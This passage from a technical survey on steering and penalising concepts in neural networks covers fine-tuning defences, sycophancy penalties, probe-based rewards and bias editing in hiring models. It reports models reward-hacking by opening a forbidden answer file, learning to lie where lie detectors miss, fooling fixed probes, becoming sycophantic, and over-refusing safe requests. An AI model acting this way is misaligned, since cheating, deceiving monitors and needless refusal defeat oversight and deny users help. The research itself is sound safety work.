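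**Training on swaps.** Interchange intervention training turns the swap test into a training objective. Engineers choose in advance which part of the network should hold the concept, copy its value from one input to another during training, and penalise the network if its output differs from the intended algorithm's. For example, copying *b* = 1 from a picture of a water bird into a picture of a land bird on land, with a matching tag, should change the output to 1. This requires *w*₁ − *w*₂ − *w*₃ = 1. The ordinary training pictures require *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ = 1, so *w*₁ must be 1.

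The swap therefore forces the network to use the bird, even if nobody has noticed the tag. It doesn't stop the network from also using the background and the tag, because weights of (1, 0.5, −0.5) also satisfy both equations. A network with those weights would make errors if the background and the tag disagreed, so a "must not affect" rule still needs its own penalty or swaps.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* reported better results with this method than with extra labels or extra data. This is more direct evidence than Wang and Zhu's that the network uses the concept, because both the training and the tests depend on what happens when the concept changes. But the tasks had known algorithms that could supply the right answer after each swap, and no such algorithm exists for most photographs.

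*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) pulls a concept towards a direction chosen before training. For each labelled example, it adds a loss of 1 − *z* · *v*, where *z* is the activation scaled to length 1 and *v* is the chosen direction. Another loss keeps the activations from all collecting in one region.

They tested this on small autoencoders that encode and rebuild colours, and labelled about 83 of 96,064 training examples as red. Removing the chosen direction from the activations raised the error for red from 0 to 0.28 and left unrelated colours unchanged. Permanently deleting the weights for that direction also damaged cyan, until they added a loss that kept other colours away from the direction.

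They report the best of 60 trained models for each experiment, but red ended up in the intended place in all 60. The task is a more serious limitation, because it involves neither a classifier nor a shortcut. Placing red in a known direction makes it easier to find and remove, but does not make a later layer use it.

*Gradient routing* also controls where a network learns something. Engineers choose which weights each training example may change. For instance, they could let pictures of empty lakes and forests update only one part of a network, hoping that the network learns backgrounds there, and then delete that part. Researchers have mainly used the method to isolate knowledge that they want to remove later, so there is little evidence about whether it can make a classifier use a required concept.

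The evidence for requiring a classifier to use a concept is weaker than for penalising its use of a shortcut. Tests on images that break the usual correlation confirmed that the penalties removed known shortcuts from large image models. Training on swaps enforces the use of a concept most directly, but mostly where the right algorithm is already known.

### When balanced data is the better choice

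The simplest alternative to a penalty is to collect examples in which the shortcut and the class disagree. In the two-number classifier, a single water bird on land adds the equation *w*₁ − *w*₂ = 1. The only solution to this and *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 is (1, 0), which the penalty also selects. Like a penalty, this method can miss other shortcuts. If the photographer's tag still matches the class in the new picture, the network can keep using the tag.

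Balanced data is usually better than a penalty when people can collect and label enough of it. It doesn't require access to the network's activations or an estimate of a concept direction, and it shows the network the correct answer in the cases where it would otherwise fail. It also works for concepts that the network encodes too poorly, or in too many directions, for a penalty to cover.

A penalty makes more sense when such examples are rare, expensive or impossible to obtain. An engineer may still be able to estimate the direction from images that have concept labels but no class labels, as in the Waterbirds experiment. Dreyer and colleagues add that cleaning or resampling the data often requires retraining the whole model, whereas their penalty needs only brief further training. Penalties also suit conditional rules, which could otherwise require balanced examples for every combination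 of context and concept.

The chest X-ray study falls between these cases. The researchers estimated the directions from 600 X-rays balanced for disease and drains, so they already had images in which the two were uncorrelated. Someone with such images should set aside enough of them for a reliable test, then train on the rest, and add a penalty if worst-group accuracy is still too low.

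## Controlling what language models learn during fine-tuning

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on less data to shape how it responds. Three kinds of fine-tuning are common:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce example responses.
- *Preference training* shows it pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.
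- *Reinforcement learning* has the model produce its own responses, scores them with a reward, and makes high-scoring responses more likely.

All three can teach a model something nobody intended. Example responses may combine a useful skill with a nasty tone, preferred responses may agree with the user too readily, and a model may earn its reward by cheating. Engineers who can find the unwanted concept in the activations have four main ways to act on it:

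1. Remove the concept's direction during fine-tuning.
2. Add the direction during fine-tuning, so that the weights do not need to learn the concept.
3. Penalise the concept's influence on the preference score.
4. Subtract a probe's score for the concept from the reward.

### Removing or adding a direction

Casademunt and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* in 2025. Engineers find one or more directions for an unwanted concept, then subtract each activation's component along those directions throughout fine-tuning. The subtraction applies both when the model computes its output and when the training algorithm computes the weight adjustments. After fine-tuning, they stop subtracting.

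*Preventative steering*, which Chen and colleagues introduced the same year, does the opposite:

1. Collect responses that show the unwanted trait and responses that show its opposite.
2. Compute the difference of means *v* between the two sets of activations. Chen and colleagues call this a persona vector.
3. Add ε*v* to the activations at a chosen layer throughout fine-tuning, where ε sets the strength.
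4. Stop adding it once fine-tuning ends.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that if the vector for an unwanted trait is added during fine-tuning, the model doesn't have to shift along that direction to fit the data.

For example, suppose the training responses show a trait with a strength of 1. The model's weights produce a strength of θ, which starts at 0, and the vector adds ε. If the loss is ½(θ + ε − 1)², training changes θ until θ + ε = 1.

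| Strength of the vector (ε) | Loss at the start | Initial push on θ | Trait after training, without the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | +1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |

At a strength of 1, the vector supplies the whole trait, so the weights learn none of it. At a strength of 2, the vector supplies too much, so training pushes the weights away from the trait.

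Concept ablation would delete the trait during training, so θ could not affect the loss and would keep its starting value. This prevents the model from learning a new trait but doesn't remove one it already has. If θ started at 1, it would stay at 1 under ablation, whereas steering with ε = 1 would bring it down to 0. Real models can also learn a trait through directions that neither method covers.

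### How well the two methods work

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested preventative steering by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious advice. Another language model then rated how "evil" its answers to open-ended questions were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 91.9 after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.5 with preventative steering. A random vector of the same length barely helped, so the benefit depends on the vector's direction.

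They compared this with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts tell the model to show the trait and later prompts omit that instruction. Inoculation prompting lowered the score to 31.5, slightly more than steering did. But steering was much better at reducing a trait the model already had. When they continued training an already malicious model on malicious data, the score ended 61 points lower with steering than with ordinary training, but only 0.7 points lower with inoculation prompting.

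Steering also interfered with harmless learning. When trained on a version of the data with every response in capital letters, the ordinary model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, while the model trained with steering wrote 50.8%. Stronger steering almost eliminated the malicious answers but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that such methods make a model worse at learning the narrow behaviour in its training data.

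Concept ablation has weaker support. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared it with preventative steering and other methods on nine tasks, using models from five families with up to 70 billion parameters. Each dataset taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one. In one task, the training responses were in French and gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. The model was meant to learn to answer in French without developing emergent misalignment, a side effect in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model harmful on other topics.

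For the same reduction in the unwanted trait, preventative steering kept more of the wanted trait on average than concept ablation did. Three tasks involved traits that a prompt could not reliably bring out, such as writing in an unfamiliar cipher. Preventative steering worked on two of these, while concept ablation did only slightly better than inoculation prompting, which was among the weakest methods.

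Riché and colleagues got the best average results with their own method. It attaches a small module that already has the unwanted trait, keeps that module fixed while the model learns the task, and then discards it. But the confidence intervals were wide, so the ranking could change on other tasks.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that penalising selected internal features suppressed emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. The misalignment returned with longer training, even when the layers after the penalised one stayed fixed. Penalising more features reduced it again.

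### Why adding the trait prevents it

At the start of fine-tuning, Grant and colleagues also measured which way training would push the activations. Without any defence, it would push them slightly towards "evil" (cosine 0.012). With the steering vector, it would push them away from "evil" (−0.021), and with inoculation prompts the cosine was close to zero (0.002).

They then controlled the push directly, without adding a vector. Forcing it to point away from "evil" gave a score of 0.5 after one pass through the malicious data, compared with 90.0 for ordinary training. Forcing it towards "evil" gave a score of 97.7 even on harmless data. This is good evidence that the direction of the push affects what the model learns, though some forced runs also made the model much less coherent.

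Removing the push altogether barely changed the score, which was still 89.6. This is a reason to doubt concept ablation, which also blocks the push along the concept's direction. But concept ablation also deletes that direction while the model computes its output, and Grant and colleagues did not test the two together.

The loss followed the same pattern as in the small example. It was lowest at a strength of 0.75, where the vector supplied about as much of the trait as fitting the data required, and the push changed sign near that strength. Stronger vectors raised the loss but gave better protection, with the score falling from 33.3 at a strength of 2 to 2.8 at a strength of 9.

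Steering can reverse the push without lowering the trait score much. For hallucination (making up facts), it clearly reversed the push but lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0. Grant and colleagues therefore describe the reversal as one cause of the protection, not a full explanation.

### Sycophancy from preference training

Some unwanted traits barely show in individual training examples. Fel and colleagues studied one such trait, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with users too readily. They and Grant work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so has a commercial interest in showing that these methods work.

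They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an openly released model with 7 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training. This method compares how training has changed the log-probabilities of the two responses in a pair:

margin = (change for the preferred response) − (change for the rejected response)

The loss falls as the margin grows. To measure sycophancy, Fel and colleagues asked the model a factual multiple-choice question, told it that its answer was wrong, and recorded how often it changed the answer. Sycophancy rose considerably during preference training, although a language-model judge found it in fewer than 1% of the training examples. The judge also found it more often in rejected responses than in preferred ones.

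The likely cause is the way the pairs were made. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote most of the preferred responses, and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic, so training on the differences between the two may pass on its sycophancy even if no example is obviously sycophantic.

This explains why filtering out the 30,000 pairs that most strongly activated a sycophancy probe reduced sycophancy only slightly. Like filtering, inoculation prompting and adjusting the reward for individual examples reduced sycophancy only by giving up some of the benefit of preference training, much as a lower learning rate would.

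Fel and colleagues had more success with the influence penalty they had used on image classifiers. They took the sycophancy direction from the model as it was before preference training and penalised the square of its influence on each pair's margin, with weight λ.

For example, if removing sycophancy from the activations reduces the margin from 0.7 to 0.4, the influence is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.09λ. The model can still increase the margin by writing more accurate or clearer answers, because accuracy and clarity don't depend on the sycophancy direction.

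With the gradient × input measure of influence, the model stayed about as sycophantic as before preference training and kept most of the gains on six general benchmarks. The penalty also worked on OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Other measures of influence did not work, including shuffle, which had done well on Waterbirds. The measure therefore needs to be tested for each task.

Preventative steering with the same direction did moderately well. How engineers apply the vector also matters in preference training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen refusal by adding a refusal vector while the model processed the preferred responses. This worked poorly, and training made the model less responsive to the vector. They got better results with a version meant to account for what the data taught, so that the model had less to learn.

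The sycophancy test would give a perfect score to a model that never changes its answers, even if some of its first answers were wrong. A better test would also check whether the model accepts a user's correction of a real mistake.

### Cheating during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model can discover bad behaviour that no training example contains. Engineers can discourage it with a probe:

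shaped reward = task reward − λ × probe score

Fel and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, using a puzzle in which the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target. The exact value was in a file that the model could open but had been told not to read. A correct solution on attempt *n* earned a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/*n*.

Suppose one response cheats by opening the file and succeeds on its first attempt, earning a reward of 1.0, while an honest response succeeds on its second attempt and earns 0.9. Ordinary training favours the cheating response. If the probe scores are +1 for the cheating response and −1 for the honest one, and λ is 0.4, subtracting λ times the probe score changes the rewards to 0.6 and 1.3, so the honest response now earns more.

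Fel and colleagues used two kinds of reader to detect cheating: a probe fitted to the model's own forbidden and permitted actions, and a difference of means from artificial examples of cheating on programming tasks. They then tested the trained models on chess puzzles where a forbidden file contained the best move. They had not trained the models on chess.

| | Read the file, number puzzle | Solved honestly, number puzzle | Read the file, chess | Solved honestly, chess |
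|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 15% | — | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary training | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Training with probe-based rewards | Almost 0% | 96% to 98% | At most 0.4% | 48% to 71% |

These figures are averages over three training runs. Under ordinary training, cheating became the dominant behavior within about ten updates. Using a random direction did not prevent this, and discarding responses that read the file prevented it in only one of three runs.

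The honest scores on the number puzzle call for some caution because the target was always the lowest number in the range. A model could learn this pattern instead of reading the file and still be counted as solving the puzzle honestly. The chess results are better evidence because no such pattern revealed the best move.

This task also made cheating easy to detect, because opening a file leaves a record. An engineer could subtract a fixed penalty each time the model opened the file, but the main comparison did not include that option. Probes would be more useful for detecting cheating that leaves no record, but this experiment doesn't show how well they would work in that case.

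### Harmful answers

A probe's score can also provide the whole reward. Fel and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusal behaviour had been removed, both of which readily answered harmful requests. They computed a harmfulness direction from harmful and safe answers, then scored each new answer by measuring that direction in a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the answer. A separate penalty discouraged the trained model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

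On 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench collection, the average harmfulness score fell from about 0.70 to 0.01 for both models. These requests had been used to choose which version of each model to report, so the table shows results on other requests.

| Training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Safe requests answered, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | Safe requests answered, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
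| None | 0.73 | 91% | 0.72 | 89% |
| Preference training | 0.38 | 91% | 0.52 | 90% |
| Training directly against a probe | 0.21 | 91% | 0.30 | 86% |
| Reward from the frozen model | 0.01 | 67% | 0.03 | 81% |

The models trained with the frozen-model reward refused 14% to 20% of the safe requests used for choosing a version. Mistral did worse on new safe requests, failing to answer a third of them. So the large fall in harmfulness comes partly from the models refusing more in general. The researchers also ran each setting only once. After long training, the models produced repeated refusals or long moralising passages that still scored as harmless.

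### Training directly against a probe

The "training directly against a probe" row uses a method that Libon and colleagues developed independently in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). The method differs from a probe-based reward in how the probe's score affects training.

When the probe's score is used as a reward, the training algorithm can treat it as a fixed number, so the model improves by making low-scoring responses more likely. Libon and colleagues instead send the gradient through the probe into the model's activations. The model can then lower the score by changing its activations without changing its response.

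This happened when they kept the probe fixed. Its loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40. When they updated the probe after every training step, the score fell substantially.

Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the trained models' responses to harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Other responses, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text. A probe can mark an answer as bad without specifying what a good answer would be, so this kind of training probably also needs example refusals.

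The same method worked better for honesty. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes, then checked whether it contradicted its stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score on 100 test prompts rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe in each supervised layer, and to 0.75 with several. The answers stayed coherent, and general ability did not fall. This supports the wider claim that probes can improve behaviour, though it doesn't independently test Goodfire's reward method.

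### Rewarding corrections of false claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to teach Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, to correct its own false statements. They also work at Goodfire. Their method has four steps:

1. One probe finds factual claims in a response, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. The model sees the suspicious claims and chooses whether to keep, retract or correct each one.
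3. Further probes, which read a frozen copy of the original model, score the retraction or correction.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring retractions and corrections more likely.

A larger model with web search labelled the examples used to train the probes. Scoring a correction with a probe then cost about one ninetieth as much as asking the larger model to score it.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of this reduction depended on running the probes after training. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate, and 13 came from fixing the flagged claims. The same monitoring reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% in Gemma without this training, so the training added much less than 58%.

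### Lie detectors in preference training

Developers can use a probe to help people label training data instead of putting it in the reward. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using a probe that flags possible lies. Experts review the flagged responses. Cheaper reviewers judge the rest, and they tend to prefer a convincing lie to an unwelcome truth.

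In one of their examples, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks the app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened. Admitting the incident earns a reward of 1. Denying it earns 2 if the detector misses the lie and −1 if the detector catches it. If the detector catches a share *p* of lies at random, the average reward for lying is:

2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p*

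This is higher than the reward for honesty only if *p* is below one third. But the detector's misses are not random, so a model that learns which lies the detector misses can get more reward by lying even when *p* is much higher.

Cundy and Gleave observed this in Llama 3.1 8B. After reinforcement learning with detectors that caught less than about 70% of lies, the model lied in more than 85% of its answers, and the detector missed most of these lies. Direct preference optimisation kept the rate below 25% with realistic detectors. They suggest that the rate was lower because this method trains the model on a fixed set of responses, which gives it less chance to discover which lies the detector misses.

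Reinforcement learning also produced honest models when the lie detector was accurate enough or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting behaviour. The researchers recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, and a separate detector to check whether the model has learned to fool the one used for labelling.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, 2026) repeated the experiment on larger models. With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in a test set, undetected lies made up 34% of a 1-billion-parameter model's answers after training, and 14% of a 405-billion-parameter model's. The larger model's lower rate is encouraging, but 14% is still high for such an accurate detector.

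They also tried giving flagged responses a low reward without asking an expert. This caused no statistically significant increase in deception, so skipping the expert could make the method much cheaper. But the detector needs training data that resemble the data it will classify. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on a different dataset, it flagged so many truthful responses that it was impractical.

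### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on where the unwanted concept enters training. If example responses visibly show it, preventative steering is the natural method to try first. If it comes from small differences across many preference pairs, filtering is unlikely to catch it, and an influence penalty makes more sense. If the model develops the behaviour by itself, the reward has to discourage it.

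| Problem | Method | Largest model tested | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example responses teach a bad trait along with a useful skill | Preventative steering | 70 billion parameters | Also weakens useful learning |
| The model might start using a concept it does not use yet | Concept ablation | 70 billion | Did worse on average than preventative steering |
| Preference data spread a trait across many pairs | Influence penalty | 32 billion | Tested on one kind of sycophancy, and sensitive to the measure of influence |
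| The model learns to cheat for reward | Subtracting a probe score from the reward | 9 billion | Tested on cheating that was easy to observe |
| The model gives harmful answers | Reward from a frozen model | 8 billion | Refuses many safe requests |
| The model contradicts its beliefs under pressure | Training against probes that keep updating | 14 billion | Tested on one honesty benchmark |
| The model makes false factual claims | Probe-based rewards for corrections | 12 billion | Most of the benefit requires the probes to keep running |
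| Reviewers miss lies in preference data | Lie detector during labelling | 405 billion | Needs a very accurate detector suited to the data |

A language model trained on recruiters' preferences between job applicants would probably need an influence penalty for gender. Each choice might look reasonable by itself even if recruiters slightly favoured men overall, so filtering would have little to remove. Nobody has tested the penalty on this task, so the developer should also swap the gender on pairs of résumés and check that the model's preferences stay the same.

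## Correcting a trained model without retraining it

Developers may discover only after training that a model relies on a concept it should ignore. They can then correct the finished model in three places:

- *The activations.* An extra step edits the activations each time the model runs, to remove a concept or add one. The weights stay the same.
- *The weights that write a direction.* Changing these weights stops a layer from producing the concept.
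- *The last layer.* Developers fit only the final step, from activations to output, on balanced data.

### Removing a direction

The simplest way to remove a concept is the projection from amnesic probing, where *u* is the concept direction scaled to length 1:

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *u*)*u*

This sets the activation's position along *u* to zero for every input. Affine editing sets it to a neutral value *m* instead, usually halfway between the average positions of inputs with and without the concept:

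*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *u* − *m*)*u*

Both edits damage any other concept whose direction overlaps with *u*. Suppose that in a résumé screener, being a woman adds (1, 0) to the activation and nursing experience adds (0.6, 0.8). The score is 0.6*a*₁ + 0.8*a*₂, and applicants who score above 0.8 get an interview. If such experience is equally common among men and women, the gender direction is (1, 0) and *m* is 0.8.

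| Applicant | Activation | Original score | After projection | After affine editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man without experience | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Woman without experience | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Man with experience | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.64 | 1.12 |
| Woman with experience | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.64 | 1.12 |

Both edits remove the gender gap of 0.6, but they also reduce the value of experience from 1 to 0.64. After projection, nobody gets an interview. Affine editing keeps the average score at 0.8, so the experienced applicants still get one.

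LEACE would preserve the full value of experience here, but only because experience is balanced between men and women. Lee and colleagues list damage to related concepts as an open problem in controlling concepts.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested affine editing on hiring decisions. They gave language models real résumés for IT jobs, changed the names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and compared how often the models recommended an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, and the main results average over all four.

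In a simple version of the test, the instructions seemed to work. The gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants was about two percentage points or less for the four open models. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from the company's careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

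The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Meta's page included passages about diversity, but deleting them made little difference. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

Race and gender never appeared in the models' explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the applicant's identity changed. In one case it accepted Tamika Williams "despite some format issues" and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because the format was outdated.

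Karvonen and Marks then corrected the four open models. They estimated directions for race and gender from a separate set of artificial scenarios by taking the difference of means, with each number divided by its standard deviation. As a model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint along both directions, at every layer and every word.

This reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked on anonymised résumés whose only hint of race was a college alumni network, such as that of Howard University, a historically Black institution, which is good evidence that the directions represent more than particular names. Karvonen and Marks contrast this with earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, in which erasing a race subspace found by distributed alignment search roughly halved the bias but worked poorly with new prompts.

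The table shows how the correction affected general ability (measured by the multiple-choice exam MMLU) and the share of applicants accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
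| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

General ability barely changed except in Gemma-3 12B. In early trials, plain projection had damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to removing bias, but this can't fully explain Gemma-3 12B's 13.5-point rise. The largest average gap they report for any model is 12 points. Closing a gap of that size by raising the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate would increase the overall rate by only 6 points, so the correction must also have changed how the model judged applicants in general.

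The gap in interview rates is an average, so it can hide changes in opposite directions. The researchers should also report how many résumés still get a different answer when only the name and pronouns change. The study covered two racial groups and two genders, and most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description.

### Editing the weights

Developers can also build a projection into the weights. If a layer adds *Wx* to the activation, replacing *W* with *W* − *uu*ᵀ*W* stops that layer from adding anything along *u*. Making the same change to every part of the model that writes to the activation has the same effect as projecting at every step, but requires no extra code when the model runs.

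*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes a way to choose what to delete without collecting example images. It uses singular value decomposition to split weight matrices in the image model CLIP into components. Each component reads one direction and writes another, with a strength given by its singular value. The last four layers have 4,096 components. An automatic method described each one with five concepts, and GPT-5-mini rated from 1 to 5 how closely those concepts related to backgrounds or locations. To make CLIP less sensitive to the background in Waterbirds, the researchers set the strength of every component rated 3 or higher to zero.

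This automates the search for a shortcut, but a description of a component is weaker evidence than a test of whether the network uses it. A component described by both "lake" and "duck" might get a score of 3, and deleting it could also remove information about the bird.

### Letting people choose which features to remove

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method in which people inspect the features a classifier uses and switch off the irrelevant ones. They don't have to name the shortcut in advance.

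The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They then corrected the classifier in three steps:

1. Estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature affects the classifier's answers, and keep those with a large effect. This left 67 features.
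2. Inspect the text that activates each feature most, and the words it makes more likely. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, such as ones that promoted words associated with women.
3. Set those 55 features to zero whenever the classifier runs.

They tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, where 50% is chance.

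| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then further training on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT worked almost as well as balanced training, without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. However, the researchers had created the gender shortcut themselves, so they knew what to look for. Someone who didn't know might have kept some of the gender features. The method also needs features that people can understand. When the researchers tried it with single neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

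Later researchers turned this task into a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, called spurious correlation removal. It selects features automatically by how much they contribute to a probe for the shortcut. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) found that scores with and without a language model to filter out uninterpretable features correlated at 0.81. *SAEBench* (2025) defines the score as:

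score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

For the original SHIFT result, this would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured much lower scores with an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, 0.17 after removing 10 features and 0.35 after removing 500. But the score sometimes fell as an autoencoder trained, which would imply that training made the autoencoder worse. On artificial data with known features, removing many features gave better autoencoders lower scores. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use this benchmark to evaluate sparse autoencoders. Its low scores are therefore poor evidence against SHIFT, especially since SHIFT relies on people to choose the features.

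*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on the same biographies, its method of finding relevant features needed fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a model already encodes the right concept but gives it too little weight, changing the last layer may be enough. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposed this approach, called deep feature reweighting. Developers keep every earlier layer fixed and fit a new last layer to a small dataset in which each combination of class and shortcut is equally common.

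The method fails if the earlier layers mix the two concepts too thoroughly. Suppose the last layer receives only *b* + 2*g*, where *b* (bird) and *g* (background) are again 1 for water and −1 for land. Water birds have values of 3 on water and −1 on land, and land birds have 1 on water and −3 on land. Wherever the last layer puts its threshold, it will misclassify every bird in at least one of these four groups.

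Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*) tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts.

Another option is to rewrite the last layer in terms of named concepts and delete one of those concepts. Lee and colleagues describe a method that can remove "dog" from the evidence for "table" when dogs and tables often appear together in the training images. The method requires a good direction for each concept but no balanced data.

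### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Steering adds a multiple of a concept direction *v* to the activations *a* while the model is in use, giving *a*′ = *a* + α*v*. A positive α pushes the model towards the concept, and a negative α pushes it away.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make a model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

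| Method | Steering score | AUROC for detecting the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few weights | 0.615 | — |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. This supports the advice to use different directions for detecting a concept and for changing it. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

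*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that sparse autoencoders did badly partly because their features were poorly labelled. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features by matching them to the tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites, the features then steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because they were simpler, so the comparison with the earlier LoRA score may overstate how well the features did. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled" damage to the model, which makes it less suitable for products than for research.

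Beaglehole and colleagues, who find directions with recursive feature machines, are more optimistic about steering. The preprint of their *Science* paper, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), covers hundreds of concepts and reports that newer and larger models were easier to steer, and that steering sometimes improved a model's abilities more than prompting did. The tests differ from those in *AxBench*, so the results don't directly conflict.

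Prompting may not be the best way to correct a model, even though it leads in *AxBench*. The benchmark tests whether a model can express a concept on request, whereas a correction often has to stop a model from using one. Karvonen and Marks's prompts told the models to ignore race and gender, but in realistic settings the models still used them.

### When to retrain instead

A run-time correction is usually the fastest option. Developers can estimate a direction from a modest set of examples, apply it the same day and switch it off if it causes problems. Undoing a change to the weights requires a saved copy of the original weights.

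The main disadvantage is that the rest of the model can't adapt to the edit. If the direction overlaps with useful information, the later layers lose that information, whereas during training the task loss pushes the weights to recover it from elsewhere. The gain from further training after SHIFT shows how much this can matter.

Anyone who runs the original weights without the extra correction step gets the uncorrected model. Later fine-tuning can also change how the model encodes the concept, as it did in Fel and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, so developers should re-estimate the direction after every update.

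Affine editing makes sense as a first response to a gender gap in a résumé screener that is already in use. If the edit changes the overall acceptance rate as much as it did for Gemma-3 12B, the developer should stop using the screener until retraining has fixed the problem.

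## Checking the model after enforcement

A penalty measures a concept's influence along one chosen direction, so it can fall to zero while the model still uses the concept. For example, the résumé screener's late layer produced two numbers, *a* for the years of relevant experience and *g*, which is 1 for a woman. Its score was 2*a* − 3*g*. If an engineer penalises the weight on the second number, training could change the first number to *a* − 1.5*g* and the weights to 2 and 0. The penalty would then be zero, but the score would still be 2(*a* − 1.5*g*) = 2*a* − 3*g*.

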